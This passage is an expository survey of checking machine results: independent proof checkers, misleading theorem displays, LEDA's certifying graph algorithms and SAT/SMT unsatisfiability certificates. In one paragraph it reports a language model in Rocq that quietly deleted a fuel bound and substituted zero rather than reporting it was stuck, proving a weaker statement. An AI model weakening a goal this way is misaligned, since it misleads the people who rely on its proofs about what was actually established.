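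Stored proofs can also outlast the programs that check them. Lean 3 had several external checkers, but none worked with Lean 4, because the developers had rebuilt most of the system. Moving proofs between different proof assistants is even harder. Pollack wrote in 1997 that the phrase "in the same logic" made experts "roll on the floor with laughter". Researchers have since proposed Dedukti as a common checker and have expressed the logics of HOL, PVS and others in it. Dedukti implements the language that Färber describes. A sceptic who checks a translated proof must also believe that the translation preserves the theorem's meaning.

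Keeping proofs takes storage space and checking time. Färber reports that files for Dedukti can reach gigabytes, and he wrote a small checker that uses several processor cores at once to check them faster. According to Adams, the main text of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took HOL Light about 1.3 billion primitive inference steps. A complete record needs an entry for each step, unless it leaves some for the checker to recompute.

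LCF-style systems can also keep proofs on request. *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (2013) notes that Isabelle's kernel can produce full proof terms for independent checking, though not by default, and that these terms are usually large and unreadable. In practice, the two designs differ mainly in whether they keep proofs by default.

### Is it a derivation?

Pollack's first question about a machine-checked proof is whether it is a derivation in the stated formal system. If nanoda accepts an exported Lean proof, and nanoda is correct, then the exported statement follows from the axioms in the exported file by the rules of Lean's logic. This guarantee applies only to that run and that statement, but the user doesn't have to trust the author, the tactics or Lean's own kernel. A faulty export program can't make a correct nanoda accept an invalid proof. It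 can, however, export a valid proof of a different statement, so the user has to read the statement that nanoda received, not the one in the author's file.

The guarantee also depends on the logic being consistent. Carneiro proved in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent after adding any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. But his proof doesn't apply directly to Lean 4, whose kernel handles nested types and other additions.

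The rest of the trusted base, from the checker's code down to the hardware, must also be correct. A second checker helps only with errors that the two don't share. Pollack hoped to show that believing a machine-checked proof raises only the same issues as believing an ordinary one, but he concedes that he can't quite do it. Someone who relies on a computer also relies on physics, and a formal proof that the computer works correctly would be too long to believe without a trusted proof checker.

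### Does the statement mean what people claim?

A human reader must still answer Pollack's second question, about what the theorem means. The proof is too long to search by eye, so that reader must trust a program to list the assumptions. Pollack hopes that shared libraries will reduce the work of reading definitions, since a definition that many mathematicians have read and used is less likely to mean something unexpected.

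A proof can succeed for a reason its author didn't intend. *A Qualitative Comparison* gives the example of an implication whose condition can never be met. For instance, a checker will rightly accept a proof that every number smaller than itself is prime, because no number is smaller than itself.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how a language model working in Rocq got stuck on a statement that included a bound on "fuel", a count that limits how long a program may run. The model deleted the bound and filled in zero for the fuel instead of reporting the difficulty. Rocq accepted the proof of the weakened statement, and the researchers noticed the change when they came to prove the top-level theorem. Later proofs often expose a weak lemma in this way, but no later proof depends on the final theorem, so people have to read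 that one with particular care.

Pollack lets readers skip the proof itself, but Paulson wants proof scripts that people can read. He argues that if a definition is wrong, the proof won't follow the expected line of reasoning, and a reader may notice.

### When the display misleads

Freek Wiedijk named one kind of misleading display "Pollack-inconsistency". According to Kubota's message to the Isabelle mailing list, Wiedijk calls a system Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it has printed.

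Adams shows how HOL Light fails this test. HOL Light prints "there exists" as `?` and "for all" as `!`, and it lets a program give a variable almost any name. Adams names a variable `!y. y` and proves that some x is equal to it, which is trivially true. HOL Light displays the theorem as

> ?x. !y. y = x

A reader will take this to mean that some x equals every y, which is false for numbers. The kernel worked correctly. According to Adams, Wiedijk also found display problems in Isabelle, Coq and Mizar.

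Missing types cause failures that are harder to notice. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) considers a pair of constants, c and d, that both have type α. If the printer writes the pair as (c, d), without types, a system that reads it back will infer a more general formula in which c and d may have different types. The printer has to add type annotations to prevent this, ideally as few as possible so that people can still read the result.

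A printed formula can mislead readers even if the system reads it back correctly. If someone configures both the parser and the printer to swap "True" and "False", the swaps cancel out when the system reads a formula back, but readers see the wrong word. Pollack therefore asks for an official notation with simple, published rules, which the checker itself can print. With an independent checker that has its own printer, such as nanoda, readers at least don't have to rely on the original system's display.

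A notation that leaves nothing out is hard to read, though. Adams prints the statement "if x < y then x ≤ y" in HOL Light's primitive syntax, with every type and bracket shown, and it fills six lines. He expects that auditors would read whole theorems in this form much more slowly and make mistakes.

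## LEDA's graph algorithms and the witnesses they output

A Rocq or Lean proof object contains a complete proof of one theorem. A program that answers many questions of the same kind can output much less with each answer, because people can prove once what that kind of evidence shows. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who started LEDA (the Library of Efficient Data Types and Algorithms) in 1989, came to this approach through a bug in the library.

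Many of LEDA's programs work on graphs. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two vertices. It is planar if it can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. In 1991 LEDA gained a planarity test based on an algorithm by John Hopcroft and Robert Tarjan. McConnell and colleagues recount that in 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a planar drawing of it. Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find the bug. The algorithm was correct, but the program implemented it incorrectly.

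When the program answered "planar", it also output an embedding that users could inspect, but it gave no evidence for the answer "non-planar". Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way that users can easily check. By 1994 they had a planarity test that did so, and they later rewrote much of the library on the same principle. An algorithm that outputs a witness with every answer is now called a certifying algorithm. By 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100, although parts of LEDA, including its number types, still had none.

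### The witness predicate and the witness property

A checker is sound because of a fact about mathematics and a fact about code. McConnell and colleagues separate the two by defining a witness predicate W, a mathematical condition on an input x, an output y and a witness w. The checker is a program that decides whether W(x, y, w) holds. The mathematical fact is the witness property:

> If φ(x) and W(x, y, w) hold, then ψ(x, y) holds.

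As before, φ is the precondition on the input and ψ is the postcondition that a correct output satisfies.

McConnell and colleagues also require, informally, that W be trivial to decide and that the witness property have a simple proof. Without the first requirement, W could be ψ itself, which would make the witness property obvious but leave the checker to solve the original problem. Without the second, the witness could be a complete record of the program's run. A checker could easily replay the run, but proving the witness property would mean proving the whole program correct. McConnell and colleagues accept that whether an algorithm counts as certifying is partly a matter of taste.

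The algorithm's designer has to prove that every correct answer has a witness, since the witness property doesn't imply this. The proof often relies on a hard theorem, but users don't need to know the theorem or its proof.

### Common divisors and two-colourings

For 21 and 15, a certifying algorithm outputs the greatest common divisor 3, with the integers −2 and 3 as its witness. As with 84 and 30 earlier, the equation 21·(−2) + 15·3 = 3 shows that no common divisor is larger. If the checker tested only whether the output divides both inputs, it would also accept 1, which has no witness because 21s + 15t is a multiple of 3 for all integers s and t.

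Euclid's algorithm needs little extra work to find the witness. Dividing 21 by 15 leaves 6, which is 21 − 15. Dividing 15 by 6 leaves 3, which is 15 − 2·6. Substituting 21 − 15 for 6 gives 3 = 3·15 − 2·21.

A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be coloured red and blue so that every edge joins a red vertex to a blue one. The colouring is the witness for a "yes" answer, and an odd cycle (a closed loop with an odd number of edges) is the witness for "no". Colours would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible with an odd number of edges.

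The usual algorithm finds both kinds of witness. Take a loop of five vertices a, b, c, d and e. The algorithm colours a red, its neighbours b and e blue, and their neighbours c and d red. The edge between c and d then has two red ends, so the algorithm traces the colouring back from c through b to a, and from d through e to a. These two paths and the edge cd form a loop of five edges. A loop found this way is always odd, because two vertices of the same colour are either both an even number of steps from the start or both an odd number. The two paths therefore have an even total length, and the edge joining their ends makes the length of the loop odd.

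### Witnesses for planarity

To show that a graph is planar, LEDA outputs a combinatorial embedding, which lists the edges at each vertex in counterclockwise order. A drawing would also be a witness, but it is hard to check quickly that no edges cross. The checker follows an edge to its far end, leaves by the next edge on that vertex's list, and continues until it is back where it started. It repeats this until it has used every edge once in each direction, and counts the closed walks. In a planar drawing, each walk goes around one region, counting the outside of the graph as a region.

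By a version of Euler's formula, the lists for a connected graph with n vertices, m edges and f closed walks come from a planar drawing exactly when n + f = m + 2. For example, a triangle with a fourth vertex in the middle, joined to the three corners, has 4 vertices, 6 edges and 4 closed walks, and 4 + 4 = 6 + 2. If the program lists the middle vertex's edges clockwise by mistake, the checker finds only two closed walks, one of 3 steps and one of 9, and rejects the embedding because 4 + 2 is not 8.

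For a non-planar graph, LEDA outputs a Kuratowski subgraph, a part of the graph that is either K₅ or K₃,₃, possibly with extra vertices along its edges. K₅ has five vertices, with an edge between every pair. K₃,₃ has two groups of three vertices, with an edge from each vertex to every vertex in the other group.

Euler's formula shows that neither graph is planar. A planar drawing of K₅, with 5 vertices and 10 edges, would have 7 regions. Each region touches at least three edges and each edge touches at most two regions, so there can be at most 6 regions. K₃,₃ has 6 vertices and 9 edges, so it would need 5 regions. It is bipartite and therefore has no triangles, so each region touches at least four edges, which allows at most 4 regions. Adding vertices along the edges doesn't make either graph planar.

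Users need only this easy half of Kuratowski's theorem. The hard half, that every non-planar graph contains such a subgraph, guarantees that the program can find a witness. To find one, LEDA's first certifying version went through the edges one at a time and removed each edge if the rest of the graph stayed non-planar. This was simple but slow, because it meant repeating the planarity test for every edge. Mehlhorn and Näher later devised a method whose running time is proportional to the size of the graph. Producing and checking witnesses still makes planarity testing 2 to 10 times slower.

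The checkers for the two answers total 130 lines, compared with 900 for the planarity module. The 95-line checker for Kuratowski subgraphs is the longest in LEDA.

### Proving that a matching is as large as possible

A matching is a set of edges, no two of which share a vertex. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a dating service that wants to arrange as many dates as possible. Each client is a vertex, and an edge joins two clients who might suit each other. It is easy to see that a proposed set of dates is a matching, but much harder to see that no larger matching exists.

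In the loop of five vertices, the edges ab and cd form a matching. A third edge is impossible because three edges without shared vertices need six vertices. The witness that LEDA uses, an odd-set cover, extends this argument to every graph. It gives each vertex a whole-number label so that each edge either has an end labelled 1 or joins two vertices with the same label, which must be 2 or more. If nᵢ is the number of vertices labelled i, no matching can have more edges than

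> n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Edges in a matching share no vertices, so at most n₁ of them can have an end labelled 1. Each edge between two vertices labelled 2 uses up two of those vertices, so there are at most ⌊n₂/2⌋ such edges, and the same goes for higher labels. In the five-vertex loop, labelling every vertex 2 gives ⌊5/2⌋ = 2, so the matching of ab and cd is as large as possible.

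Jack Edmonds showed in 1965 that every largest matching has an odd-set cover whose bound equals the matching's size. His proof is difficult, but users need only the counting argument above to verify a result. LEDA's matching module has 280 lines, and its checker has 26.

Most of LEDA's witnesses for matching and network problems come from a general method, linear programming duality. Suppose a program must maximize x + y, where x and y are not negative, x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 5. It outputs x = 2 and y = 1, which gives 3. Its witness is the pair of multipliers ⅓ and ⅓. Multiplying the last two inequalities by ⅓ and adding them gives x + y ≤ 3, so no better solution exists.

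Commercial solvers for such problems round their numbers, and some of their answers are wrong. They also report which equations determine the solution, so a checker can solve those equations again in exact fractions and find the multipliers. The solver's fast arithmetic then only needs to be accurate enough to identify the right equations.

### When the input breaks the precondition

McConnell and colleagues distinguish three grades of certifying algorithm by how they behave on inputs that violate the precondition. On inputs that satisfy it, all three stop with a correct output and a valid witness.

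| Grade | On an input that breaks the precondition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly certifying | It stops and proves either that the input is bad or that the output is correct anyway, and shows which | Colouring a planar graph with five colours |
| Certifying | It stops and proves that the input is bad or the output is correct, but may not show which | Binary search in a sorted list |
| Weakly certifying | It may run forever, but if it stops, it proves as much as a certifying algorithm | Trying random values until they satisfy a formula that is supposed to have a solution |

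The grades coincide for problems such as planarity testing, where every graph is a valid input.

A planar graph with n ≥ 3 vertices has at most 3n − 6 edges, so some vertex has at most five neighbours. The five-colour algorithm removes that vertex, colours the rest of the graph and puts the vertex back in a colour that its neighbours don't use. If the vertex has five neighbours, the algorithm first merges two that aren't adjacent, so that they get the same colour and one colour is left over. On a non-planar graph, the algorithm may find too many edges, or five neighbours that are all adjacent to one another. It then outputs the steps that led there as a proof that the graph is non-planar. But it may also succeed, as it does on K₅ by giving each vertex its own colour, and the user then gets a correct colouring without learning that the graph is non-planar.

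An algorithm designer can turn a weakly certifying algorithm into a strongly certifying one by running a certifying test of the precondition first. The test can take longer than the algorithm itself, as it does for binary search.

A checker can accept wrong output if its tests rely on a precondition that has been forgotten. Suppose a program outputs the distance D(v) from a starting point s to every vertex v of a road network. A checker can test that D(s) = 0, that D(v) is at most D(u) plus the road's length for every road from u to v, and that equality holds for at least one road into each vertex other than s. If all lengths are positive, these tests prove the distances correct without a witness. But suppose a road of length 1 leads from s to u, and roads of length 0 lead from u to v and back. Distances of 0 for all three vertices then pass every test, although u and v are 1 away from s,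 because the roads between u and v satisfy the equality test for both. If lengths can be 0, the program must therefore also output a witness that numbers the vertices, so that the number rises along each road of length 0 used to pass the equality test.

Writing a checker also helps developers notice missing preconditions. For instance, one early LEDA program relied on the unstated assumption that every vertex had at least one edge.

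### Verifying LEDA's checkers

When people asked how they could be sure the checkers were right, Mehlhorn used to reply that they were "simple programs with little algorithmic complexity". He and his co-authors later verified three of them, for connectivity, shortest paths and largest matchings (Alkassar et al.).

Alkassar, Böhme, Mehlhorn and Rizkallah used VCC, an automatic verifier for C programs, to prove that each checker always stops on valid input and accepts exactly when the witness predicate holds. They proved the witness properties in Isabelle, which is better suited to mathematics, and then added them to VCC as axioms.

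LEDA's one-page matching checker turned out to omit a test, but two accounts differ about which one. According to the 2011 introduction, the checker doesn't test whether any two chosen edges share a vertex. According to the later paper on the verification framework, it doesn't test whether the chosen edges belong to the graph. Either omission would let the checker accept a wrong answer. Given the five-vertex loop and its correct odd-set cover, a checker without the first test would accept the edges ab and bc, which share b. A checker without the second would accept ac and bd, which are not edges of the loop. Both sets contain two edges, which is the correct number.

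The verified checkers are C versions of LEDA's C++ code, because VCC handles only C. Users of the C++ library therefore don't benefit directly from the proofs.

Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn, in *Verification of Certifying Computations through AutoCorres and Simpl*, repeated the work on the connectivity checker using Isabelle alone. The checker's witness gives each vertex except a chosen root an edge towards the root, and each vertex's distance from the root along these edges. The verified C program stored this distance in a type too small for some graphs. If the type holds numbers up to 65,535, a chain of 200,000 vertices has no acceptable witness, because even with the root in the middle, the ends are about 100,000 steps away. The checker would therefore always reject the correct answer "connected" for this graph. This is consistent with the earlier proof, which didn't show that every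 connected graph has a witness the program can store. VCC had automatically confirmed that the numbers couldn't overflow, but Noschinski and colleagues had to prove this by hand and noticed the problem while doing so.

They also verified the checker for Kuratowski subgraphs, using a translator from C to Isabelle that other researchers had built to verify seL4, an operating system kernel. They preferred to rely on this translator rather than VCC because it is much simpler. The checker has about 300 lines of C. Its proof has 3,200 lines, plus 1,400 lines of general tools that later projects can reuse. The proof for a version of the checker in a more abstract language took only 1,300 lines. Much of the difference came from C's limited-size integers, even though the program does little more with numbers than compare them and add 1. Mehlhorn recalled that each of LEDA's advanced algorithms had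 taken several months of work to implement, and verifying a checker took less time.

They formally define a planar graph as one with no Kuratowski subgraph, without mentioning drawings. Their Isabelle proof therefore shows that an accepted graph contains K₅ or K₃,₃ in the required form. Concluding that the graph can't be drawn without crossings still requires the argument from Euler's formula, which they did not formalise. They also did not verify the checker for planar embeddings.

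### Checkers that run the program again

In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a way to check programs that output only an answer. Their checker can use random numbers and run the program on other inputs. As McConnell and colleagues summarise it, the checker accepts with high probability if the program is correct on every input, and rejects with high probability if the program is wrong on the input being checked. If the program is right on this input but wrong on another, the checker may accept or reject.

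One problem they studied is whether two graphs G and H are the same apart from the names of their vertices. Suppose a program answers that they are different. A checker can toss a coin to choose G or H, rename the vertices of the chosen graph at random, and run the program on G and the renamed graph. If G and H are different, a correct program answers "same" exactly when the coin chose G. If they are the same, the renamed graph doesn't show which graph was chosen, so the program has only an even chance of giving the answer the checker expects. After 20 rounds, the chance that the checker accepts the wrong answer is about one in a million.

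Blum and Kannan's method works on existing programs, whereas a certifying algorithm often requires new code and sometimes new mathematics. But their method needs access to the program, while the user of a certifying algorithm can check an answer sent from a remote computer. Blum and Kannan also allow the checker to be arbitrarily complicated if it is fast enough, and they assume that its code is correct, which is a significant assumption given the mistake in LEDA's one-page checker.

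A checker can also use randomness without rerunning the program. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check whether C = AB for matrices of 0s and 1s with arithmetic modulo 2. The checker picks a random column vector r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Each comparison takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices.

Certifying algorithms can't always avoid this small chance of error without losing speed. If a fast randomised algorithm that usually gives the right answer also produced witnesses that a fast, deterministic checker could test, users could rerun it until the checker accepted and would never get a wrong answer. For some problems, the fastest known algorithms have a chance of error, so an equally fast certifying version would be a new discovery.

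### Can every program be certifying?

McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness has a weakly certifying version that takes at most a constant factor longer. If every input is valid, this version is strongly certifying. The witness consists of the program's text, the correctness proof and a record of the run. The checker verifies the proof and replays the run.

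This construction doesn't help a programmer who wants certification because they can't produce a correctness proof, and the checker still has to repeat the whole computation. McConnell and colleagues admit that it is impractical. They had set out to prove the opposite, that some programs can't be made certifying without becoming slower, and they present the result mainly as encouragement to keep looking for natural witnesses.

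When there is a precondition, the theorem can't guarantee more than weak certification. One example is the task of running a program s on an input x, given that s eventually stops on x. Running s solves this task, but a certifying algorithm H would also have to stop when s does not. Suppose H exists, and let P be a program that takes any program s, runs H with s as both the program and the input, and outputs something different from H's result. P always stops, because H does. When P runs on its own text, H must output what P outputs, but P's output differs from H's, so H can't exist.

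Some colleagues objected that, under the universality result, too much counts as certifying, and suggested limiting the witness's length and checking time to a polynomial in the input size. This would exclude every yes-or-no problem that lacks short, easily checked proofs for both answers. McConnell and colleagues rejected the limit because people had certified answers to much harder problems. In 2009, for example, David Applegate and colleagues certified a shortest tour through 85,900 cities. The general method is to divide all tours into groups, such as those that use a certain road and those that don't, and prove for each group that none of its tours is shorter than the one found.

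### Witnesses that are slow to find or check

A graph is 3-connected if removing any two vertices leaves the rest connected. In 1973 Hopcroft and Tarjan published an algorithm that tests for this in time proportional to the size of the graph. In 2000 Carsten Gutwenger and Petra Mutzel reported that the algorithm wrongly classified some graphs as 3-connected, and they corrected it.

To show that a graph is not 3-connected, a program can output two vertices whose removal splits it. A witness that the graph is 3-connected is a list of edges to contract one after another, merging the two ends of each, until only four vertices remain, with an edge between every two. If both ends of each edge have at least three neighbours when it is contracted, the original graph was 3-connected. In 2010 the best methods for finding such a list took time proportional to the square of the number of vertices. McConnell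 and colleagues think a slow certifying program is still useful, because it may be fast enough for small graphs and can supply test cases for a faster one.

A priority queue stores numbers and returns the smallest on request. The work needed to check it depends on how soon the user needs to know about an error. A checker that catches every error immediately must make at least about (n log n)/5 comparisons to monitor n insertions and n removals, which is as much work, up to a constant factor, as running the queue.

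A checker can do far less work if it may report errors late. For each number in the queue, it stores the largest value that the queue has returned as the smallest since that number was inserted. If a queue holding 3 and 5 wrongly returns 5, the checker records that the remaining number should be at least 5. It detects the error only when the queue returns 3, and by then the user may already have acted on the wrong answer.

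## SAT solvers and certificates that no solution exists

Most of LEDA's witnesses are no larger than the graphs they describe. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), only a "yes" answer is known to have such a short witness.

The SAT problem is to decide whether the variables of a formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. SAT solvers take the formula as a list of clauses, all of which must be true. A clause joins literals with "or" (written ∨), and a literal is a variable such as a or its negation ¬a. Engineers use SAT solvers to verify hardware, and mathematicians use them on problems with too many cases to check by hand.

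A solver that answers "satisfiable" outputs the variable values it found, and a checker can confirm them in one pass through the clauses. "Unsatisfiable" means all 2ⁿ ways of setting n variables violate at least one clause. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, note that certificates for this answer are exponentially large in the worst case unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. The largest certificates at recent competitions are starting to reach a terabyte.

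### Refuting a formula by unit propagation

Take these four clauses:

1. a ∨ b
2. a ∨ ¬b
3. ¬a ∨ b
4. ¬a ∨ ¬b

Each of the four possible assignments makes one clause false. With hundreds of variables, there are too many assignments to list, so a proof instead adds new clauses until it reaches the empty clause, which has no literals and so can't be true.

The basic tool is unit propagation. If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining literal must be true. A program applies this rule repeatedly until nothing more follows or some clause has only false literals, which is a conflict. To test a new clause by reverse unit propagation (RUP), a checker assumes that all its literals are false and then propagates. If this leads to a conflict, no assignment satisfies the old clauses while making the new one false, so the new clause follows from them.

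Two RUP steps refute the example:

- Clause 5 is a. Assume that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, and clause 2 is false.
- Clause 6 is the empty clause, so there is nothing to assume. Clause 5 forces a to be true, clause 3 forces b to be true, and clause 4 is false.

The checker can't start with the empty clause, because the original clauses all have two literals and none of them forces anything.

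Solvers can write such proofs with little extra work. A typical solver guesses values, propagates their consequences, and learns a new clause from each conflict to avoid repeating the same bad combination. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) reports that most learned clauses pass the RUP test, so the solver can list them in order. The annual SAT Competition also used to accept a more detailed kind of proof, which derives each clause by combining earlier ones in pairs. The organisers dropped it because participants found such proofs too complicated to produce and too large to store, according to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020).

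### Steps that discard solutions

The DRAT format adds two kinds of step to RUP. The first, deletion, removes clauses the solver no longer needs. Removing a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, so even a mistaken deletion can't lead to a false refutation.

The second kind, called RAT, covers simplifications that lose some solutions. For instance, a solver can add the clause a to the formula a ∨ b, because ¬a appears nowhere in the formula, so setting a to true can't make any clause false. The new clause doesn't follow from the formula, since it rules out the solution in which a is false and b is true, but the formula remains satisfiable.

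A RAT step can add a clause C that contains a literal x if, for every clause D that contains ¬x, the clause made by combining C with the rest of D passes the RUP test. The checker ignores clauses that the proof has already deleted, so a deletion can make a later RAT step valid.

To see why this is safe, suppose an assignment satisfies the old formula but makes C false. Changing x from false to true makes C true, and only clauses that contain ¬x could become false. For each such clause D, the test guarantees that C or the rest of D was true before the change. C was false, so the rest of D contains a true literal, which changing x doesn't affect. So if the old formula has a solution, the enlarged one does too. If a series of such steps ends in the empty clause, the original formula has no solution.

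RAT steps also let a solver introduce new variables as abbreviations and exploit symmetries. Heule and colleagues state that adding and deleting RAT clauses can express every technique used in the leading solvers of the time.

### Hints that remove the search

A DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that propagate at each step. The LRAT format, introduced in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), gives every clause a number and lists the clauses to use. If 1 stands for a and 2 for b, the proof above becomes

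```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line gives the clause number 5, the literal 1, a zero to end the clause, and the hints 1 and 2. The second line gives clause 6, which has no literals, and the hints 5, 3 and 4.

The checker looks up the hinted clauses in order. Each must force a literal, except the last, which must be false. If the first line had the hints 1 and 3, clause 1 would force b to be true. Clause 3 would then be true, so the checker would reject the step even though the clause a follows from the formula.

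### The Boolean Pythagorean Triples problem

Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two sets so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with a² + b² = c²). Heule and colleagues showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7824 but not for those from 1 to 7825.

Their formula has a variable for each number, which is true if the number is in the first part. Each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, the clause x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅ puts at least one of the numbers in the first part, and ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅ puts at least one in the second. The formula for 7825 has 18,944 clauses. Heule and colleagues removed clauses that couldn't affect the answer. Since the two parts are interchangeable, they also placed 2520, which occurs most often, in the first part. They then split the problem into a million cases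 and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days.

The full proof justifies the simplifications, refutes each of the million cases and shows that the cases cover every possibility. It takes up almost 200 terabytes in DRAT format. Compression reduced this to 14 terabytes, which was still too much to share, so the researchers published 68 gigabytes of data describing how they had split the problem into cases. With this data, anyone could regenerate the proofs in about 13,000 hours of processor time and check them in another 16,000. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports that the link to the data was dead in August 2026.

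The solver's results also show why 7825 can't be added. Once 2520 is in the first part, every valid division of the numbers up to 7824 puts 5180 and 5865 together in one part and 625 and 7800 together in the other. Both pairs form a triple with 7825, since 5180² + 5865² = 625² + 7800² = 7825², so 7825 fits in neither part. But Heule and colleagues don't know whether anyone can prove the result without a huge case analysis.

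*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, using a checker formally proved correct. Solving the cases again took 508 days of processor time and produced 175 terabytes of proofs. Adding hints to the proofs took 871 days and enlarged them to 389 terabytes, and checking them took another 2,608 days. Adding the hints and checking the result took almost seven times as long as solving the cases.

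### Checking while the solver runs

Eight years later, *Happy Ending* (2024) proved that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon that contains none of the other points. By then the solver CaDiCaL could write LRAT directly, and the researchers sent its output straight to cake_lpr, a verified checker running on another processor core. Solving and checking all 312,418 cases took 17,300 hours of processor time. The certificates came to 180 terabytes, about 2.3 times the estimated size in DRAT format, but the researchers never had to store them. The checker easily kept up, finishing each case as soon as the solver did.

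A sceptic who has no stored certificate has to solve the problem again. Szeider did so in 2026, sending 174 terabytes of certificates into Lean as the solver produced them, and obtained a Lean theorem that other proofs can use. His checker is proved sound for every possible stream of data, so a corrupted stream can make the check fail but can't produce a false theorem. The checker keeps only the clauses that are still in use, and it needed less than 4 gigabytes of memory for a certificate of about 500 gigabytes.

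On a 276-megabyte certificate, Szeider's tool needed about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest separate verified checker he considered. Users must also trust Lean's compiler and runtime system, because Lean's kernel accepts the compiled checker's result as an axiom without repeating the check.

### What a verified checker leaves open

Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen verified the proof checker cake_lpr in HOL4, another descendant of LCF. CakeML's verified compiler extends the correctness proof to the machine code. When such a checker accepts, the formula in the input file has no solution, however unreliable the solver was. Users still have to trust HOL4's kernel, the operating system, the hardware and the formal statement of what the checker does. That statement must define how the bytes of a file represent a formula. For example, Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*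 (2026) proves that if its LRAT checker accepts, the input bytes represent some formula and that formula is unsatisfiable.

Philipp also found that three proof checkers, including the widely used drat-trim, accepted invalid certificates for satisfiable formulas. His verified checkers rejected them all.

The largest remaining risk is usually the encoding, the translation of the original problem into clauses. The theorem about cake_lpr doesn't cover whether the clauses correctly represent a problem about hexagons or Pythagorean triples. Heule and colleagues wrote their encoder in 19 lines of C so that people could check it by reading. If the encoder had left out a triple, the result would still stand, because the remaining clauses would be unsatisfiable on their own. But if it had included three numbers that aren't a Pythagorean triple, the formula might have been unsatisfiable only because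 of those extra clauses, and every certificate would still have passed.

Encodings that make solvers fast are often harder to read. *Happy Ending* replaces a simple encoding with one that has fewer than half as many clauses and made a sample case about six times faster to solve. It separately checks that the changes are valid and that the case split is complete, so readers can concentrate on the simple encoding.

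Szeider recommends writing the encoder in Lean and proving that if its output is unsatisfiable, the mathematical claim is true. A mistake in the encoding then makes the proof fail, and people only have to read the statement of the final theorem. He did this for several problems, including a proof that 18 is the smallest number of people that guarantees four mutual acquaintances or four mutual strangers.

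### The SAT Competition's proof rules

The SAT Competition first required certificates in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas in 2013 and extended the requirement to all Main-track entrants in 2020. Under the 2026 rules in SAT Competition's *Output Format*, Main-track entrants choose one of three sets of checking tools (DPR, GRAT or VeriPB), each of which includes a verified checker. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* disqualifies a solver for a single wrong answer or incorrect certificate. The other tracks require satisfying assignments but no proofs of unsatisfiability.

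At the SAT Competition 2025, solvers had 5,000 seconds per formula and the checking tools had 45,000, according to Codel, Fazekas and colleagues in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*. If the checker ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved. They report that checking generally takes about as long as solving, but that LRAT checking is much faster, and they ask whether a future track should score the combined solving and checking time.

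Proofs are harder to handle when hundreds of processors work together and exchange learned clauses. A Karlsruhe research group won the 2026 Parallel track with its solver Mallob, which did not produce proofs. The group also entered a version that checked its reasoning in real time. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) describes this version as "significantly weaker overall" but extremely trustworthy. The checked version also ran a different solver on each processor, so checking may not account for the whole difference in performance. The group has developed PalRUP, a format that lets many processors write and check parts of a proof at the same time.

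### Pseudo-Boolean and SMT solvers

Pseudo-Boolean solvers work with inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. For example, adding x + y ≥ 1, y + z ≥ 1 and x + z ≥ 1 gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3, so x + y + z ≥ 1.5. Since the sum x + y + z is a whole number, it must be at least 2. The VeriPB format can record steps like these, which would take many more lines if written as clauses. The certificates can show that a formula is unsatisfiable or that no better solution exists. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition has separate tracks for solvers that produce certificates and for those that don't, and its 2025 rules required certificates to be in VeriPB format.

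SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers handle formulas that also mention things such as numbers and functions. They typically treat a statement like n > 0 as a single true-or-false variable and pass the resulting formula to a SAT solver. They then add clauses that express facts about numbers, such as ¬(n > 0) ∨ ¬(n < 0). A certificate has to justify these clauses and any simplification of the input, as well as the SAT solver's reasoning. It also can't use RAT steps freely. The argument that RAT steps are sound changes one variable and keeps the others fixed, but this may be impossible in SMT, where n > 0 can't become true while n < 0 stays true.

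Proof checking is less mature for SMT than for SAT. Philipp describes existing SMT checkers as either unverified and prone to skipping steps, or limited to part of what the solvers do. He extended the SMT solver z3 to write certificates for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Verified checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 of Verus's queries about 20 programs. But the programs all came from his own projects, and he doesn't claim the format covers arbitrary code.

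He also found a solver, Sundance, that proved the wrong problem unsatisfiable. Users of SMT solvers can add an assumption and withdraw it before asking a question. Sundance ignored the withdrawals, so it could answer "unsatisfiable" because of a withdrawn assumption. Its certificate was a valid refutation of the formula it had built, and a verified LRAT checker accepted it. Philipp's own SMT checkers avoid this kind of error by reading the user's original file themselves.

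### Solvers that nobody has reviewed

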